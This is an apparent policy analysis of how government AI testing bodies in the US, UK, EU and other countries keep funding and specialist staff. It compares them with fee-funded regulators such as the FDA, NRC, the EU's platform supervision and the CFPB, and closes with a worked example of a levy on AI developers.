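Staff and output are harder to score. To judge staff fully, we would need to know which evaluators worked there in January 2025 and where each of them works now. If most are still there, or if NIST has replaced them with people just as good, the December score is too low. The output score depends on which users we consider. For an outside researcher or a company choosing a model, it has fallen close to zero since June. An official who reads the classified results might rate the output higher than in May.

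### Separating the effects of funding and political control

The order of events largely separates the two explanations. The institute had about $15 million a year from October 2024 to September 2026, more than in its first year. During those two years it lost its first director and an unknown number of staff, got a new name and remit, went through two more directors, and stopped publishing. These events came before the loan ended, so its end cannot explain them. Staff could have left early in anticipation, but in February 2025 the end of the loan was still 19 months away, while the threat of dismissal was immediate.

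More money would not have prevented most of these events either. With a budget of $27 million, the institute would have had more evaluators on probation in February 2025, and the order to stop publishing would have applied equally to a team of 59 or 33.

The institute is small because Congress has never given it more than about $10 million a year. A team of 22 to 33 people can't lose many without dropping whole areas of work. If one of three biology specialists resigns, the government loses a third of its capacity to run biology tests. Short and late appropriations also make it hard to plan hiring more than a few months ahead. Political shocks did more damage because the team was small and new.

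The two causes have become harder to tell apart since October 2026, when the loan was due to end. An evaluator who resigns this winter might be reacting to a smaller budget, the lack of a director, the ban on publishing or an offer from an AI company. A count of departures would not distinguish these reasons, but exit interviews could help.

Democrats won the House in November and will take control of it on 3 January 2027. Closures are less common under divided government in Lewis's data, so the institute should be safer. A Democratic House could defend the institute's budget and might make some of the money conditional on public reports, but it could not appoint a director or force former evaluators to return.

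## AI oversight bodies in Britain, the European Union and elsewhere

The UK institute has already outlasted its initial funding. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce to help Britain build and adopt safe AI. The taskforce turned to testing models for dangerous capabilities and became the AI Safety Institute that November. Ministers promised to keep funding it at the 2024/25 level each year for the rest of the decade, as long as it could show that it still needed the money. The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept funding it from the ordinary science budget.

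### The British settlement

Until July 2026, the institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In April 2025, DSIT (2025) allocated it £66 million for 2025/26. A spending review that June gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October, DSIT (2025) split the £240 million equally across the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30 and said the money reflected a plan to "maintain current operations".

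The planned £60 million a year is 9% less in cash terms than the institute had in 2025/26, and inflation will deepen the cut. The table shows what that sum would be worth if prices rose by 2% a year, the Bank of England's target, or by 3%.

| Financial year | Planned budget (£ million) | In 2025/26 prices, 2% inflation | In 2025/26 prices, 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 66 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
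| 2026/27 | 60 | 58.8 | 58.3 |
| 2027/28 | 60 | 57.7 | 56.6 |
| 2028/29 | 60 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| 2029/30 | 60 | 55.4 | 53.3 |

By the last year of the plan, the institute would have 16% to 19% less to spend in real terms. DSIT gave no reason for expecting the same operations to cost less. The department's overall research budget was due to grow faster than inflation, so a general squeeze cannot explain the cut. Of the nine organisations and programmes in the plan, only the institute and Britain's contribution to EU schemes would get less cash in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science, would rise from £184 million to £400 million.

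A multi-year settlement also does not guarantee a programme's funding. DSIT called its figures a guide and said it would move money away from programmes that underspent or failed to deliver.

Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, changed the plan in the institute's favour. That October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an additional £120 million, equal to half of its four-year settlement. The Treasury did not say which years the money would cover. Spread evenly over the three years from 2027/28, it would raise the budget to £100 million a year. At 2% inflation, the institute would then have 40% more in real terms in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. If the money all arrived in the first two of those years, the budget would rise to £120 million and then halve. Anyone hired with the extra money would face the kind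 of deadline that leads specialists to look for other jobs.

The government could also revise these sums at the next spending review. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) refers to that review but gives no figure for the institute in its summary of the government's plans.

The new money may also make hiring harder. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the government's package for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million. This includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the country's computer systems. Both will want biologists, security researchers and machine-learning engineers, as the institute does. The lab will also receive up to £200 million in free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would leave it relying on two companies for as much as twice the value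 of its public funding.

### Who works at the UK institute

Before it left DSIT, the AI Security Institute said it had more than 100 technical staff, drawn from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. The top salary in its August 2026 advert was £145,000. Even if 100 of them earned that much, their salaries would total £14.5 million, or 22% of the £66 million budget. Employer's pension and insurance contributions would add several million pounds. The rest of the budget pays for policy and operations staff, computing, contractors and research grants. The institute was distributing more than £15 million in grants at the time.

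The institute could therefore absorb a £6 million cut without losing any evaluators, for example by awarding fewer grants. It could also easily save about £7 million, slightly more than the planned cut, by taking the technical allowance away from 100 people on that top salary. This would preserve its posts but do more damage, because the institute would lose its main advantage in hiring over the rest of the civil service.

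The institute publishes its headcount but not its staff turnover rate or the number of people on fixed terms. Its 2024 job adverts show that it used loans and secondments of 12 to 24 months, which could add a lot to its recruitment. For example, if 20 of 100 evaluators were on two-year secondments and 15% of the other 80 resigned each year, the institute would need to replace ten secondees and 12 permanent staff annually, or nearly two people a month, to stay the same size.

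Its leadership has also changed. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had been its interim director. By the end of November 2026, its directors were Henry de Zoete and Burnikell, who wrote to Burnham in that role (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI, so at least some of the expertise at the top has carried over from the government that founded the institute, but this does not show how many of the evaluators have stayed.

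### A new home and still no statute

Burnham abolished DSIT in his first days in office, just over three years after Sunak created it. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, where it joined a new AI Taskforce responsible for the government's overall strategy. By September it was part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

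The institute knew within days where it would go, but nearly two months after the announcement, ministers admitted that a few of DSIT's other policy areas still had no department and that some staff did not know where they would work (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) quoted a consultant who had given up on getting any work done before September or October. Skilled people can leave during such a wait even when their funding is intact.

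Ball's larger worry was that Burnham had divided AI policy so widely that nobody would be in charge of it. The business department took investment and emerging technologies, while the renamed culture department took the Incubator for AI and the Government Digital Service (GDS). GDS had drawn much of its early influence from the Cabinet Office, and Ball says its new department has little political weight. The testing institute, by contrast, moved closer to the prime minister.

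So far the government has used that proximity. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, after work with their developers and the US government. The institute was also helping to plan Britain's response to a serious incident involving AI agents. At the end of November it advised that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Prime Minister Burnham called for international action on AI the same day. The timing does not prove that the institute's advice changed his mind, but a prime minister who publicly relies on a body has a reason to keep it.

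The same closeness could later harm the UK institute, as it could the US one. The UK institute has survived one change of governing party and two changes of prime minister, which is better evidence of broad support than most young agencies have, but no government has yet wanted to close it.

No law would stop such a government. The institute was a directorate of DSIT, and Burnham could move it by announcement. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's control of AI, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and of a power to stop dangerous activity. In September the chair of another parliamentary committee, quoted in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026),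 had called for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". The legal changes announced that day concerned a cybersecurity bill and incident reporting, and would not give the AI Security Institute a statute of its own. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew. It depends on the goodwill of companies that a regulator might have to punish. A law could settle the question of access, but its drafters would also have to decide whether the institute should enforce the rules itself or supply evidence to someone else. If Parliament set up a separate regulator, the two bodies would recruit from the same small group of people.

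### The EU AI Office has duties in law but not the posts

Under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, companies must tell the EU AI Office when they expect to train a model that could pose risks across the whole EU market. Companies that have signed the Act's code of practice also send the office their safety framework and a report on each such model. *Regulating AI Agents* counts 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta. The office can demand documents, investigate, impose fines and restrict a model's sale. A future European Commission could neglect the office's duties, but it could not abolish them without new legislation.

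The law guarantees the office information but not enough staff to read it. By late 2025 the office had 125 staff, against a target of 140. They worked in six units and included lawyers, economists, policy analysts and operations staff as well as technologists. Two units, one for compliance and one for safety, deal with the rules on AI agents. Others promote AI research or the use of AI for social purposes. The Commission built the office largely out of an existing directorate, so its staff includes redeployed officials as well as recruits.

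For comparison, *Regulating AI Agents* notes that METR, the private evaluation organisation, has 30 staff and works almost entirely on the risks of autonomous AI. The comparison is rough because METR invents new tests, while the office can rely partly on what companies submit. But some of its staff must be able to recognise a poor submission. The code of practice lets developers decide which tests are "appropriate", and challenging that judgement takes more expertise than checking whether a form is complete.

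The independent experts who led the drafting of the code thought the office was too small. They proposed 100 full-time staff for the safety unit and 200 for work on the Act as a whole. The office had 125 employees in total, so 200 would have meant at least 60% more people working on the Act. Amendments agreed in June 2026 added to the office's responsibilities by putting it, rather than national authorities, in charge of overseeing AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

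The office has struggled to fill its posts. Recruitment is slow, the Commission's internal procedures are demanding, and managers are under pressure to balance nationalities. Some leadership jobs stayed empty as a result. Low pay adds to the problem, although the advertised salaries make it look lower than it is. EU staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, and many receive an allowance for living abroad.

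Getting an exception to the Commission-wide pay scales would probably be harder than finding the money for better pay. The midpoint of the office's range for senior technical jobs is about $80,500, compared with $150,500 at the UK institute. Paying 100 people the British midpoint instead would add $7 million a year to an EU budget of nearly €200 billion. Britain made a similar exception with its technical allowance.

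Contract terms also limit how long staff can stay. In 2024 the Commission recruited technology specialists for the office as contract agents, who can normally work there for no more than six years. Those who arrived in 2024 will reach that limit in 2030 unless they win a permanent post, which generally means passing a competition designed for general administrators. By then they will be among the few people with several years' experience of enforcing a law on advanced AI, and companies subject to that law will have good reason to hire them.

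The Act also does not specify how the office should obtain the computing power it needs to test leading models. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that renting it from a commercial cloud company could be risky when the tests use sensitive data. The UK institute solved this problem by getting priority access to public computers.

### What happens to the EU money after 2027

The EU's AI Office gets part of its funding from Digital Europe, a programme in the EU's 2021 to 2027 budget. Its funding deadline is therefore earlier than the UK institute's, although its legal position is firmer.

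In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget for 2028 to 2034 that would merge Digital Europe with other programmes in a much larger European Competitiveness Fund. Member states and the European Parliament must agree on it. If they agree late, the EU treaties carry over the previous year's spending limits, but an expired programme still needs new legislation before it can spend. The agreement would not determine the number of evaluators, because the fund is mainly for investment in European industry and the EU decides on permanent posts in its annual budgets. The AI Office could get more money for computing and outside studies but no more staff to use them.

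The most likely danger at the end of 2027 is that the office will have all its legal duties but be too weak to perform them well. The Commission has to keep some enforcement team, so the office's strength is better judged by whether the safety unit has moved closer to 100 people and can run its own evaluations.

### National authorities under the AI Act

National market surveillance authorities are responsible for enforcing most of the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as AI in education or the courts. These authorities are usually existing product safety regulators. Governments had to designate them by August 2025, but *Regulating AI Agents* found that member states were still settling the authorities' structure and staffing in 2026.

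Germany's draft law of September 2025 proposed 100 full-time posts for its national body, the same number proposed for the AI Office's safety unit. But the German staff would also run a supervised testing scheme for companies and a help desk, so only some of them would be evaluators. Smaller countries can hardly afford teams of that size, and every country that tries to build one will compete with the EU for the same specialists.

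In June 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The extra time helps if governments use it to recruit, but it also weakens the case for hiring now, because a finance ministry can reasonably ask why an authority needs evaluators for rules that do not yet apply.

These authorities have an advantage over a new institute because they already have budgets, managers and legal powers. An AI team inside one of them does not have to secure the survival of a whole organisation. If demand for AI work fell for a year, the authority could keep the team employed on other products. The risk is that the authority never builds the team and assigns enforcement of the AI Act to inspectors whose expertise is in toys and machinery.

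Governments outside Europe are also unevenly prepared to oversee AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. This suggests that governments find it easier to open an office than to give it technical ability. But it is easier to tell from public documents whether an office exists than how skilled its staff are, so the method may exaggerate the difference.

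### Institutes in other countries

Canada is the clearest example of funding with a fixed end date. Its government launched an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute does some of its research through CIFAR, a long-established research organisation, and the National Research Council, a permanent federal body. If the government did not renew the funding in 2029, those partners could keep some of the expertise, but the institute would no longer be paying them to test AI.

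Japan and South Korea placed their AI safety institutes inside larger existing public organisations. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also allows the science minister to run a safety institute but does not require one. The institute therefore has a legal basis but little protection from a minister who opposes it.

| Body | Legal basis | When the funding ends | Staff | Output |
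|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Government decision; no statute | Settlement runs to March 2030 | More than 100 technical staff before the 2026 move | Tests of unreleased models, published research, advice to ministers |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, with duties set by the AI Act | Current EU budget ends in December 2027 | 125 in all in late 2025 | Code of practice and enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models |
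| Canada | Government decision | About 2029, five years after launch | Small central office; partner bodies do much of the research | Funded research and joint tests with other institutes |
| Japan | Government decision, inside a public IT agency | No fixed date; yearly state funding | A few dozen | Guides to evaluation and red teaming; joint tests |
| South Korea | Inside a state research institute; AI law permits it | No fixed date; yearly state funding | About 30 planned at launch | Research and joint tests of AI agents |

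The entries for Canada, Japan and South Korea mostly describe these institutes in their first year or so, and their staffing may have changed since.

The joint tests in the table can help a small institute keep working with few people. In 2025 several members of the international network tested AI agents together, including in languages that English-speaking evaluators would have struggled to assess. An institute with one good specialist can contribute to these tests, but it then depends on partners who may lose their own funding.

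Legal duties may also help capacity last by creating funded demand for oversight. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) draw on a decade of auditing AI in poorer countries to argue that capacity follows such demand. They found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of working AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and southern Asia in ten years, which they explain by the fact that nobody had to commission or pay for such work. Brazil's AI plan, for example, commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028, but less than 0.5% of that, under $21 million, is for oversight and governance.

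This argument comes from people who run an organisation that sells audits and would benefit from more demand, and it concerns systems already in use rather than unreleased models. Still, it helps explain the contrast between the EU and the UK. European regulators will need evaluations for as long as the AI Act requires enforcement, whether or not a commissioner is interested in them, while the UK institute's work depends on ministers continuing to want it. So far, however, strong interest from ministers has produced more testing capacity than the legal duty has.

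### How much five cases can show

These bodies differ in law, pay, size, purpose and political system, and five cases are too few to separate the effect of Britain's pay flexibility from the effects of its early start, intelligence agencies and large AI industry. For the same reason, the AI Office's statute may not explain why it hired more slowly than the UK institute, which has none.

Their survival so far is also weak evidence, because the five have only about 13 years of operation between them. If each had a 12% risk of closing every year, three times the American average, the chance of no closures in that time would still be roughly one in five. At the average risk of 4%, it would be about 60%. The absence of closures fits the lower risk better but is compatible with both.

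Britain's experience shows that a government can turn start-up money into a regular budget and keep the team working through changes of party, prime minister and department. This happened while public concern about AI was growing and the institute was still new, so it is weaker evidence of what a government would do once attention had moved elsewhere. In the European Union, a permanent legal duty has not been enough by itself to fill jobs.

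The next fixed deadline is December 2027, when the EU's budget ends. Canada's ends in about 2029 and Britain's in March 2030. Researchers could prepare now by recording how many evaluators each body employs, what kind of contracts they have and which tests they can run without a developer's help. Without these earlier records, nobody could tell from a later staff count how much each body had lost.

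## Budget records of regulators funded by fees or outside annual votes

Some regulators charge the firms they oversee, and a few draw money from another public body. Either arrangement could help them keep specialists after start-up money ends, because salaries would not depend wholly on an annual vote. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues found that independent US agencies with their own revenue were not significantly more likely to stay open, but they did not track staff.

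The table covers three US agencies, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and the European Commission in its role as supervisor of large online platforms. Legislators keep some control over all four.

| Regulator | Who pays | What legislators still control |
|---|---|---|
| FDA drug review | Drug companies pay most of the cost, taxpayers the rest | Renewal every five years, and the amount of fees each year |
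| NRC | Licence holders repay most of the budget | The size of the budget each year |
| European Commission (platforms) | Very large platforms and search engines | The law that permits the fee and caps it |
| CFPB | The Federal Reserve, the US central bank | The ceiling on what the bureau may draw |

### How US drug-review fees work

In the late 1980s the FDA took a median of 29 months to approve a new drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2017). Patients waited for treatments and companies lost sales. Under a law passed in 1992, companies pay for extra reviewers, and in return the FDA commits to deadlines.

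A company pays an application fee when it seeks approval and an annual fee for each prescription product it already sells. For 2027, the application fee is $4,600,753 if the application includes clinical data, and the annual fee is $416,857 per product, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Applications that need no clinical data cost half as much. Many applicants pay nothing, including small businesses with their first drug and most developers of drugs for rare diseases.

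The law on prescription drug user fees sets a total to raise each year and adjusts it for inflation and workload. The FDA then divides 80% of the total among existing products and 20% among expected applications. This split keeps fee income steady. For 2024, application fees came in 25% below their estimate, but product fees came in 6% above theirs, and the total was 0.1% short, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Because the FDA pools the money, no company pays for its own reviewer.

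Congress also wanted to stop fees from replacing tax money. The FDA may collect and spend the fees only if its ordinary budget, and its own spending on drug review, stay above their 1997 levels after inflation. These conditions work like the ban on supplanting in the police grants, but they allow large cuts. In 2025, Congress could have cut the FDA's ordinary salaries and expenses budget by about 55% before the first condition failed.

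Fees covered 7% of the cost of the FDA's drug-review programme in 1993 and 77% in 2025. According to the FDA white paper *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, the staff working on new drug reviews grew from the equivalent of 1,277 full-time workers in 1992 to 2,503 in 2004. The figure was 5,153 in 2025. Part of the later growth reflects new duties, since Congress has let the FDA spend fees on more kinds of work, such as monitoring drugs already on sale.

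Reviews also became faster. The FDA now aims to decide on a standard application within ten months of accepting it for review, and on a priority one within six, according to AgencyIQ's *the future of FDA's user fee programs is in extreme jeopardy*. The FDA probably could not have met such deadlines without the extra reviewers, though better computers and clearer applications may also have helped.

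### Late renewals and layoff warnings

The FDA's authority to collect fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency and the industry negotiate new performance goals, and Congress has generally accepted the terms unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). Legislators treat renewal as something they must pass, but they have twice acted late enough to alarm FDA staff.

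In 2017 Senator Lamar Alexander warned that the FDA would have to send layoff notices to more than 5,000 employees if Congress did not renew the agency's fees before August (RAPS (2017)). Agencies typically have to give 60 days' notice. FDA head Scott Gottlieb decided to hold the notices until after the deadline (Mezher (2017), in *Gottlieb*), and Congress renewed the fees that August.

Five years later, the FDA had only enough drug-fee reserves to last about five weeks past the deadline. If the fees had lapsed, more than 3,000 people would have received notices, according to PharmTech (2022). Robert Califf, then the FDA's head, said the uncertainty could demoralise staff and put off applicants with other offers, according to *Califf seeking Congressional assurance user fees won't run out* (Al-Faruque, 2022). Congress renewed the fees in the last days of September.

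The 2022 law required larger reserves, and by September 2025 the FDA had about 11.5 weeks' worth. The 60-day notice period is about 8.6 weeks, so managers could wait almost three weeks after a lapse before sending any notices. In 2022 they would have had to send them more than three weeks before the lapse.

The FDA's current authority to collect prescription drug user fees ends in September 2027. The agency published its proposed commitments for the following five years in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). In November, a senior FDA official said the midterm elections were unlikely to affect the renewal (RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*).

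### What happened to drug reviewers in 2025

In ordinary years the FDA has retained its drug reviewers well. The FDA's *Net Hiring Data (FY 2023-2027)* shows that its two main review centres, one for drugs and one for biological products such as vaccines, lost 359 people from a starting staff of 7,053, or about 5%, in the 2024 financial year. The federal government as a whole lost 8.4% in the calendar year. The FDA's work and prestige may explain some of the lower rate, but secure funding probably helped.

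The Trump administration then cut staff at the health department. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, expected the cuts to spare fee-funded staff, according to RAPS's *Former FDA officials, experts decry HHS staff cuts*. The two centres nevertheless shrank by 18% in the 2025 financial year, from 7,417 people to 6,100, after losing 1,544 and hiring 227. These figures include staff who worked on generic drugs and other products outside the prescription-drug programme.

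A shortage of fees cannot explain the losses. The FDA collected $1.458 billion in prescription-drug fees that year, $77 million more than the year before, and its unspent balance rose by $117 million to $414 million.

The programme's own staffing figure rose from 5,001 to 5,153 despite the fall, because it adds up paid hours over the whole year, including leave, and about 60% of the departures came in the last three months. Steven Grossman, who writes about FDA policy, told Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*, that many of these people had retired, lost their jobs or gone on leave earlier in the year. Anyone tracking an AI institute through annual full-time equivalents could miss a collapse in staffing in the same way.

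The FDA's decisions on new drugs held up better than its staffing. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* reports that only two of the 53 novel drugs approved in 2025 took more than 12 months to review, and that the FDA had extended both reviews to assess new data. But the investment bank RBC Capital Markets found that the FDA completed only 78% of approvals on time in the second half of the year, compared with 85% to 90% in the past.

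Work without a published deadline may have suffered more. BioCentury's *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025) cites eight leaders of companies and institutions who said the FDA's advice on early-stage drugs had become slower and worse. Most of the sources were anonymous and had an interest in quick answers, but the complaint is plausible because short-staffed managers would naturally prioritize the work that their fee agreement measures.

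Even with funding, the FDA has been slow to regain the experience it lost. Many managers with decades of service took early retirement, according to PharmaVoice, and departures still exceeded hires in early 2026 (Pink Sheet, *US FDA's CDER, CBER Continue Hiring Staff, But More Continue To Leave*). In November 2026, the FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

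### Nuclear fees and a shrinking industry

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. It has to recover about 100% of its budget from licence holders, except for certain excluded activities, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026). The fees make the regulator cheap for taxpayers, which removes one reason to cut it, but Congress still decides each year how much the NRC may spend.

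The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 budget is $971.5 million, of which fees should recover $818.8 million, or 84%, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*. About $188 million comes from service fees for particular jobs, such as reviewing an application, and the other $631 million comes from annual fees. Each operating power reactor pays $5.554 million a year, plus $325,000 towards the oversight of spent fuel and closed reactors.

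Taxpayers cover the excluded work, which the NRC says includes $19.3 million of preparation for regulating advanced reactors. Existing plants gain little from that work, so charging them for it would raise the same problem as charging an AI testing team's clients for new tests.

When reactors close, the owners of the remaining ones must cover the regulator's costs. Suppose that overseeing 100 identical reactors costs $500 million a year, for a fee of $5 million per reactor. If 20 close and the total cost stays the same, the fee rises to $6.25 million. The higher fee makes the weakest plants less profitable, and if five more close, it rises to $6.67 million. In practice, some costs fall with each closure, and the law limits the annual fee per reactor to roughly its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation. A regulator that reaches such a limit must shrink or ask for more tax money.

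The number of operating reactors in the United States fell from 104 in 2012 to 92 in 2022. The NRC's staff fell proportionately more, from nearly 4,000 around 2010 to fewer than 3,000 in the early 2020s, partly because the agency had hired for many new plants, most of which were never built. The decline took a decade, which gave NRC managers far more time to plan than FDA managers had in 2025. It also left the NRC short of people when interest in new reactors revived, and in 2024 Congress gave it extra hiring powers.

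AI companies' revenue could also fall sharply if investors lost confidence. A levy tied to that revenue would then cut the regulator's budget while the models already released still needed oversight.

### The EU's fee on very large platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the European Commission supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It recovers its costs through an annual fee based on each service's average monthly users, according to SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission’s decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025).

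The Commission estimates the cost of supervision. It divides that sum among the services according to their number of users and how much of the year it supervised them. It caps each provider's total at 0.05% of the provider's worldwide profit in the previous year and spreads any shortfall among the other providers.

Suppose supervision costs €30 million and three companies have 150 million, 100 million and 50 million users. Before the cap, they owe €15 million, €10 million and €5 million. If the smallest made a loss, it pays nothing and the other two pay €18 million and €12 million. Meta has objected to this feature, since a loss-making platform may need as much supervision as a profitable one. Under an AI levy with the same cap, a developer that spent more than it earned would pay nothing, however capable its models were.

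In September 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, annulled the decisions that set the 2023 fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission had set out its method of counting users in those decisions, but the law required it to do so in a separate act that applied to everyone. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the General Court provisionally kept the decisions in effect and gave the Commission up to 12 months to correct the mistake.

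Tar and Newman (2025) pointed out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* that the rulings did not settle whether the Commission may rely on other companies' data to count users. That leaves room for further lawsuits over the same income. Companies have strong reason to check a fee they are charged, whereas they have little scope to sue over a budget that a parliament votes from general taxes. The Commission first set the fee in 2023, so it is too early to say whether fee funding helps it keep specialists longer.

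### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress gave the CFPB more financial independence than the other three regulators. Under a 2010 law, the bureau's director asks the Federal Reserve for the money the bureau reasonably needs, up to 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Congress wanted to protect the bureau from lenders' influence over annual spending bills.

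A trade association for payday lenders argued that this arrangement broke the constitutional rule that only Congress may release public money. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only be a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes for spending it. Under the ruling, Congress could fund an AI regulator in a similar way.

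Secure funding did not protect the bureau from cuts by its own leadership. In February 2025 its new acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop most work and declined the next payment from the Federal Reserve, saying the bureau already had more than it needed. The bureau dismissed probationary and fixed-term staff that month. In April it tried to cut its workforce from about 1,700 to about 200, but court orders blocked most of those dismissals during 2025.

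The bureau's chief technologist, Erie Meyer, also left in February. The bureau had recruited technologists under its previous director to help examine how financial and technology companies used data and algorithms. Recent recruits were especially exposed to the February dismissals, as were the AI specialists hired after October 2023.

In July 2025, Congress cut the bureau's ceiling from 12% to 6.5%, which lowered the most the bureau could draw in 2025 from about $823 million to about $446 million. The lower ceiling will limit any attempt to rebuild, but it cannot have caused dismissals that came months earlier.

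Later that year the administration argued that the Federal Reserve had no earnings for the bureau to draw on because it had been running losses. A judge rejected this argument in December, and the bureau asked for money again in January 2026. Funding outside the annual vote protects an agency if the legislature refuses to fund it, but does little if the agency's own head does not want the money.

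### Whether fees make a regulator depend on industry

Critics of user fees worry that a regulator will favour the companies that pay its staff. The Congressional Research Service describes this concern about FDA scientists. Its earlier report, *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (Vogt and Randall, 2002), recorded the charge that faster reviews had compromised safety. Companies also negotiate the FDA's goals with it every five years, which gives them a clear source of influence.

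Some of the best evidence concerns the deadlines in the fee agreements. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drug approvals bunched just before these deadlines. The odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% range of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the data, but a larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), again linked last-minute approvals to more safety problems.

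Olson (2008) found in *The Risk We Bear* that drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious side effects after approval. But GAO reported in 2002 that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% in the eight years before the fees began to 3.5% in the eight years after.

Faster approval also helps people who need the drugs. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* that earlier access under the fee law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while the withdrawn drugs led to the loss of at most 56,000. Patients could therefore gain overall even if some rushed decisions were bad.

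None of these studies separates the effect of fee funding from the effect of the deadlines negotiated with it. A tax-funded agency would probably also rush if Congress gave it the same deadlines, and a fee-funded agency without them might not. The FDA has little direct financial reason to approve a particular drug. Companies pay an annual fee for each approved product, but because the law fixes the total, one more product mainly lowers the fee for the others.

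Califf told reporters in 2022 that he wished taxpayers paid for the whole FDA, but he credited the fees with bringing discipline to reviews. The safest lesson for AI is to keep companies' payments separate from negotiations over how evaluators work. A testing body could publish its own timetable, and a legislature could set the levy by formula, without negotiating either with the developers who pay.

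The number of payers matters too. The FDA collected annual fees on 2,781 drug products in 2025, so no single product supplied much of its income. A few companies build most of the leading AI models, so each would supply a large part of the budget of an AI regulator funded by fees.

### A levy on six AI developers

Suppose a legislature wants to raise $84 million a year from six developers whose combined annual AI revenue is $100 billion. That amount, an estimate that reappears in the proposals below, would support about 185 people at the Institute for Progress's cost per person. The first method divides the levy equally among the developers. The second charges each developer 0.084% of its AI revenue.

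| Developer | AI revenue | Equal split | Equal split as a share of revenue | Split by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $14 million | 0.035% | $33.6 million |
| B | $30 billion | $14 million | 0.047% | $25.2 million |
| C | $20 billion | $14 million | 0.07% | $16.8 million |
| D | $7 billion | $14 million | 0.2% | $5.9 million |
| E | $2.5 billion | $14 million | 0.56% | $2.1 million |
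| F | $0.5 billion | $14 million | 2.8% | $0.4 million |

An equal split is easy to administer, but it takes 80 times as large a share of F's revenue as of A's. It might lead F to sell itself to A, leaving five firms to pay $16.8 million each. Splitting by revenue is much easier on small firms, but A and B would then provide 70% of the budget. If A withheld its payment during a lawsuit, the regulator would lose enough money to employ about 74 people, compared with 31 under the equal split.

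AI revenue is also hard to define. A company that sells access to a model can easily count its AI income, but one that builds a similar model into a search engine or an office program has to estimate it. The EU's trouble counting users suggests that companies would contest any estimate. Revenue also doesn't measure how much testing a developer needs, since F might have the most dangerous model of the six.

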